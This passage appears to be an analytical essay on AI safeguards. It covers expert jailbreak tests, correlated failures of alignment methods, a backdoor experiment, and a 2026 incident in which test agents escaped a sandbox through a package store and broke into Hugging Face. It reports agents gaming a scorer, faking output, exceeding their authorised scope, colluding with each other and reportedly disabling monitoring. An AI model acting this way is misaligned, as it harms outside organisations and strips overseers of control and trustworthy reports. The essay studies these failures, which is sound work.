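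So part of the improvement may last only while the model treats the situation as a test. It is unclear how much, because a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal everything that affects its behaviour. AISI adds that models can deliberately do badly on a test when asked to, although by late 2025 it had not detected one doing so unprompted.

### Has any safeguard resisted experts?

AISI also tests safeguards by attacking them. Its experts pose as malicious users and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different requests it should refuse. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they found one for every system they tested.

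Getting past the safeguards had become harder, though. The experts needed ten minutes to get answers about biological weapons from one model. With another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. Seven hours is not long for a determined attacker, but a novice would need far more time.

The progress was uneven. Some recent models still gave way to simple, well-known tricks, and a model with strong protection on biology could be weak on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably safer. In AISI's data, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. The effort a company had put into its safeguards mattered most. This gives some support to Asimov, who relied on the engineers' effort rather than the robot's intelligence to make robots safe.

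Later results are mixed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. Passing one test doesn't make a model unbreakable, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that it said worked against the best-defended systems.

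All of this concerns people who misuse a model, like the poisoner in *The Naked Sun*. How well a model resists malicious users doesn't settle whether it might pursue a badly specified goal of its own.

### Do the methods fail together?

No single safeguard is good enough, so companies combine several. Dung and Mai asked whether the training methods in such a combination would fail for the same reasons. They judged which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven methods of making AI safe.

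Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: human ratings, AI ratings based on written principles, and training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. According to Dung and Mai, the same five conditions could defeat all three:

- The model's abilities grow too far or too suddenly for its judges to keep up.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
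- Later training on something narrow, such as insecure code, spoils its behaviour in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing one.
- The model draws the wrong lesson from its training and behaves differently in new situations.

Using all three methods may therefore add much less protection than it appears to. For example, in a 2024 experiment that Dung and Mai cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden flaw that made it misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared. The flaw survived training with human ratings, training on examples of good answers, and training against attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

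Dung and Mai found more promising combinations, such as pairing a method that reads and alters a model's internal activity with debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In their table, these two methods share only one weakness, the danger that a model draws the wrong lesson from its training. But nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. The methods with the fewest weaknesses, such as building an AI that only explains and predicts and has no goals, would probably produce less capable systems, so companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to choose them.

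The analysis rests on the researchers' judgement, and they call it exploratory. It records whether a condition might defeat a method, not how likely the condition is, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The table also lists one method as free of two weaknesses that the text says it may have. The general conclusion is still plausible, because methods that adjust the same network through the same kind of training are unlikely to fail independently.

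Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm a badly trained model can do. These include filters and sandboxes, which are the best candidates for a layer that fails for different reasons than training does. A sandbox can contain a badly trained model as long as its builders left no way out.

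## What do the AI agent break-ins of 2026 show?

OpenAI left a way out of one of its sandboxes. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents from one of the company's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it.

Two detailed reports came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) was the result of an outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Both reports discuss what the agents believed and wanted, though "believed" and "wanted" don't imply that the models felt anything. They rely on the reasoning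 that the models wrote down as they worked, which may be incomplete.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a particular weakness and must exploit that weakness to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

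Many of the tasks seem to be impossible, as 198 of them have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

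The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal store of software packages. The store was partly a safeguard, because agents didn't have to contact public websites for packages, but they used it to get out of the sandbox.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble started in May during ordinary training. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to break through the package store to get them. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

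| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got onto the internet through the store | An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the store and scanned the network around it | Traced an alert to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and closed the gaps they had found |
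| 7–8 July | Got onto the internet again through a different gap | Restarted the tests on 7 July and missed the new escape |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI admits that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

### The attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent with a large computing budget gave others hundreds of assignments. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined.

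The agents quickly worked out how to calculate their flags without touching the target programs, and they would have got full marks for submitting them. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would review the record of each agent's work and fail any that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer like that, but the agents spent days trying to fool one and broke into another company in the process.

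The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other runs of the test, with clues about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working logins in a public dataset. The next day, agents found weaknesses in Hugging Face's own servers, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server process to having administrator access in several parts of the company's system. They downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face has confirmed that the intruders reached five customer datasets but says its other models and applications were unaffected, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng.

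Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents breaking into the company's own research systems. Staff investigating the break-in found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and told the public the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the experimental model.

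### What were the agents after?

OpenAI reported that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that most of them wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 gave information about the scorer as a reason for joining, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other runs, 66 wanted logins or computing resources, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

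The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or nearly so. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to read most of this, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed on the questions with them, and could remove anything it didn't want to make public. The investigators say they have disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions.

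Why the agents kept cheating is easier to explain. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training because it sometimes earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, on a site that had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and got its reward. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on American reporting, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They point out that in the July test, an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

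### Other break-ins, and what followed

AI agents also broke into organisations other than Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations, which it attributed to misconfigured tests. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti OpenAI, oltre 100 organizzazioni colpite* reports that by October OpenAI's agents had affected more than 100 organisations, and the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for earlier unauthorised activity. The targets in these incidents included websites of American government agencies.

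OpenAI responded by suspending training of its most advanced systems and, in late September, announcing that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Press Trust of India traced the suspension to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI had started tightening its sandboxes two months earlier.

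Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the losses of control.

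These are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Was it an accident?

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. It has some evidence for this, since the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments that repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers use. Anthropic's explanation fits this reading. If testers tell a model to attack a computer and someone has connected the network wrongly, the model may attack a real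 company while doing as it was told.

But unlike a stuck valve, the agents were looking for passwords and trying to break in. Only the harm to Hugging Face could be called a side effect. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The word "outlier" is also hard to reconcile with the spreadsheet incident in May, which didn't involve hacking, or with more than 80 losses of control. The badly designed test explains the agents' opportunity and part of their motive, but not why they kept going after recognising that they were out of bounds.

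### Was it disobedience?

Many of the agents recognised that they had no permission to attack outside systems. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents acted differently. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had found a way to send email and wanted to ask a dataset's owner for access. It first asked the other agents for consent, and it dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person. These cases were rare, but they suggest that the models' safety training had some effect and that the agents could have refused.

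Disobedience describes what happened better than accident does, because no agent tried to tell a human what was going on, and only three to six considered it. The main doubt is about whose instructions the agents thought they were following. OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents, and a model that treats another agent's message as an order may not be disobeying in any simple sense. Wijk and colleagues also searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds.

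### Was it a rebellion?

This was a rebellion in the broad sense that doesn't require feelings. Its aim was a pass mark, which is the kind of aim one would expect from a machine with a badly specified goal, though it will seem absurd to anyone who expected a rebellion to be about power or revenge.

Most people think rebellion also requires an aim directed against human beings, and neither report found one. The agents did put a lot of effort into deception. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked output, apparently from small trials of ways to falsify the record. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, however, the agents' reasoning about deception was always about fooling the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only weak and rare signs of agents trying to hide from people. For example, one agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a diagnostic test.

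The agents also cared less about survival than Omohundro's chess robot would. They collected logins and computing resources, as he predicted, but some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another hesitated over giving up its remaining budget, then decided, "Sacrifice rational." This is some evidence against the idea that any machine with a goal will protect itself, although these agents mostly thought they had already failed their own tasks and had little left to protect.

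Nobody told the agents to stop during the attack, so we don't know whether they would have obeyed, which is a large gap in the evidence. The investigators also didn't ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In October, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It matters a great deal whether they did this to escape human control or because an alert was blocking a task, but the lawsuit's summary doesn't make this clear.

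People who know the case well disagree about what it means. One of the three investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. It rightly adds that the rate of catastrophes can't be worked out by counting failures like these. The attack is good evidence that AI agents will break rules together on a large scale to get a better score, but it shows very little about what they would do with more power.

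### Why did it get so far?

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, so that one agent's misbehaviour would stay in one sandbox. But the package store, which OpenAI had added for safety and convenience, tightly coupled the agents in a way its designers had not foreseen. This fits the pattern Perrow described. Once an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. The attack lasted more than two days, however, so OpenAI had more slack than the operators at Three Mile Island, and anyone watching would have had time to intervene.

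The safeguards were also weaker because nearly all the agents ran on the same model. It had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board, so it had probably learned the trick there. Hundreds of copies with the same habits can't act as checks on each other, just as Asimov's 62 identical robots couldn't. The limits on internet access and the separation between agents also both depended on the store, so an agent that could get around the store's rules could defeat both. OpenAI has since removed the store from this environment and says it is adding separate layers of network control, so that no single failure lets an agent out.

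There is less evidence about commercial pressure. Bonta blames a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", but that is an allegation in a lawsuit. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests a day after rebuilding the store, which looks hasty, but nothing as damning as Boeing's 2013 minutes has come out to explain why. Vaughan's ideas fit the known facts rather better. OpenAI describes this sort of cheating as a long-standing problem in all leading models, and people who see it every week may not be alarmed by one more case. The team that saw the message board in May also knew something important that the incident responders did not grasp in July.

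The alarms mostly worked, but nobody dealt with the underlying cause. When monitoring tools went off on 27 June, the staff let the run continue. When the tools went off again on 5 July, the staff fixed the gaps in the store but kept using a model that had learned to look for gaps, and it found another within about a day.

OpenAI now uses AI models to read its agents' reasoning during training and tests. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote about their plans quite openly, but it is easier to catch an attack when you already know what it looked like. The monitor would also be much less useful against agents that had learned to hide their reasoning or switch off the monitor.

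### What worked

Hugging Face noticed the intruders, shut them out and told the public, all within a week of the first break-in. Its staff could cancel stolen logins without knowing that the attacker was an AI. An agent proposed a change to the company's private code, but nobody merged it and it never reached the live service. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI disclosed its part within about a day of discovering it. It also gave outsiders raw transcripts and published a long list of its own mistakes, which other companies can use to check their sandboxes. This was a better response than Boeing's after the first 737 MAX crash, but it fell short of an air accident inquiry, because the manufacturer doesn't choose the dates such an inquiry covers. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7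 July or later. Their inquiry therefore covered few of the missed warnings and left out the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

The limited damage was partly luck. By 12 July the safeguards at both companies had failed, and what the agents did next depended mainly on their goal, which was to get information about a scorer. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It wrote that using the key would pose "huge ethical risks", and left the servers running.
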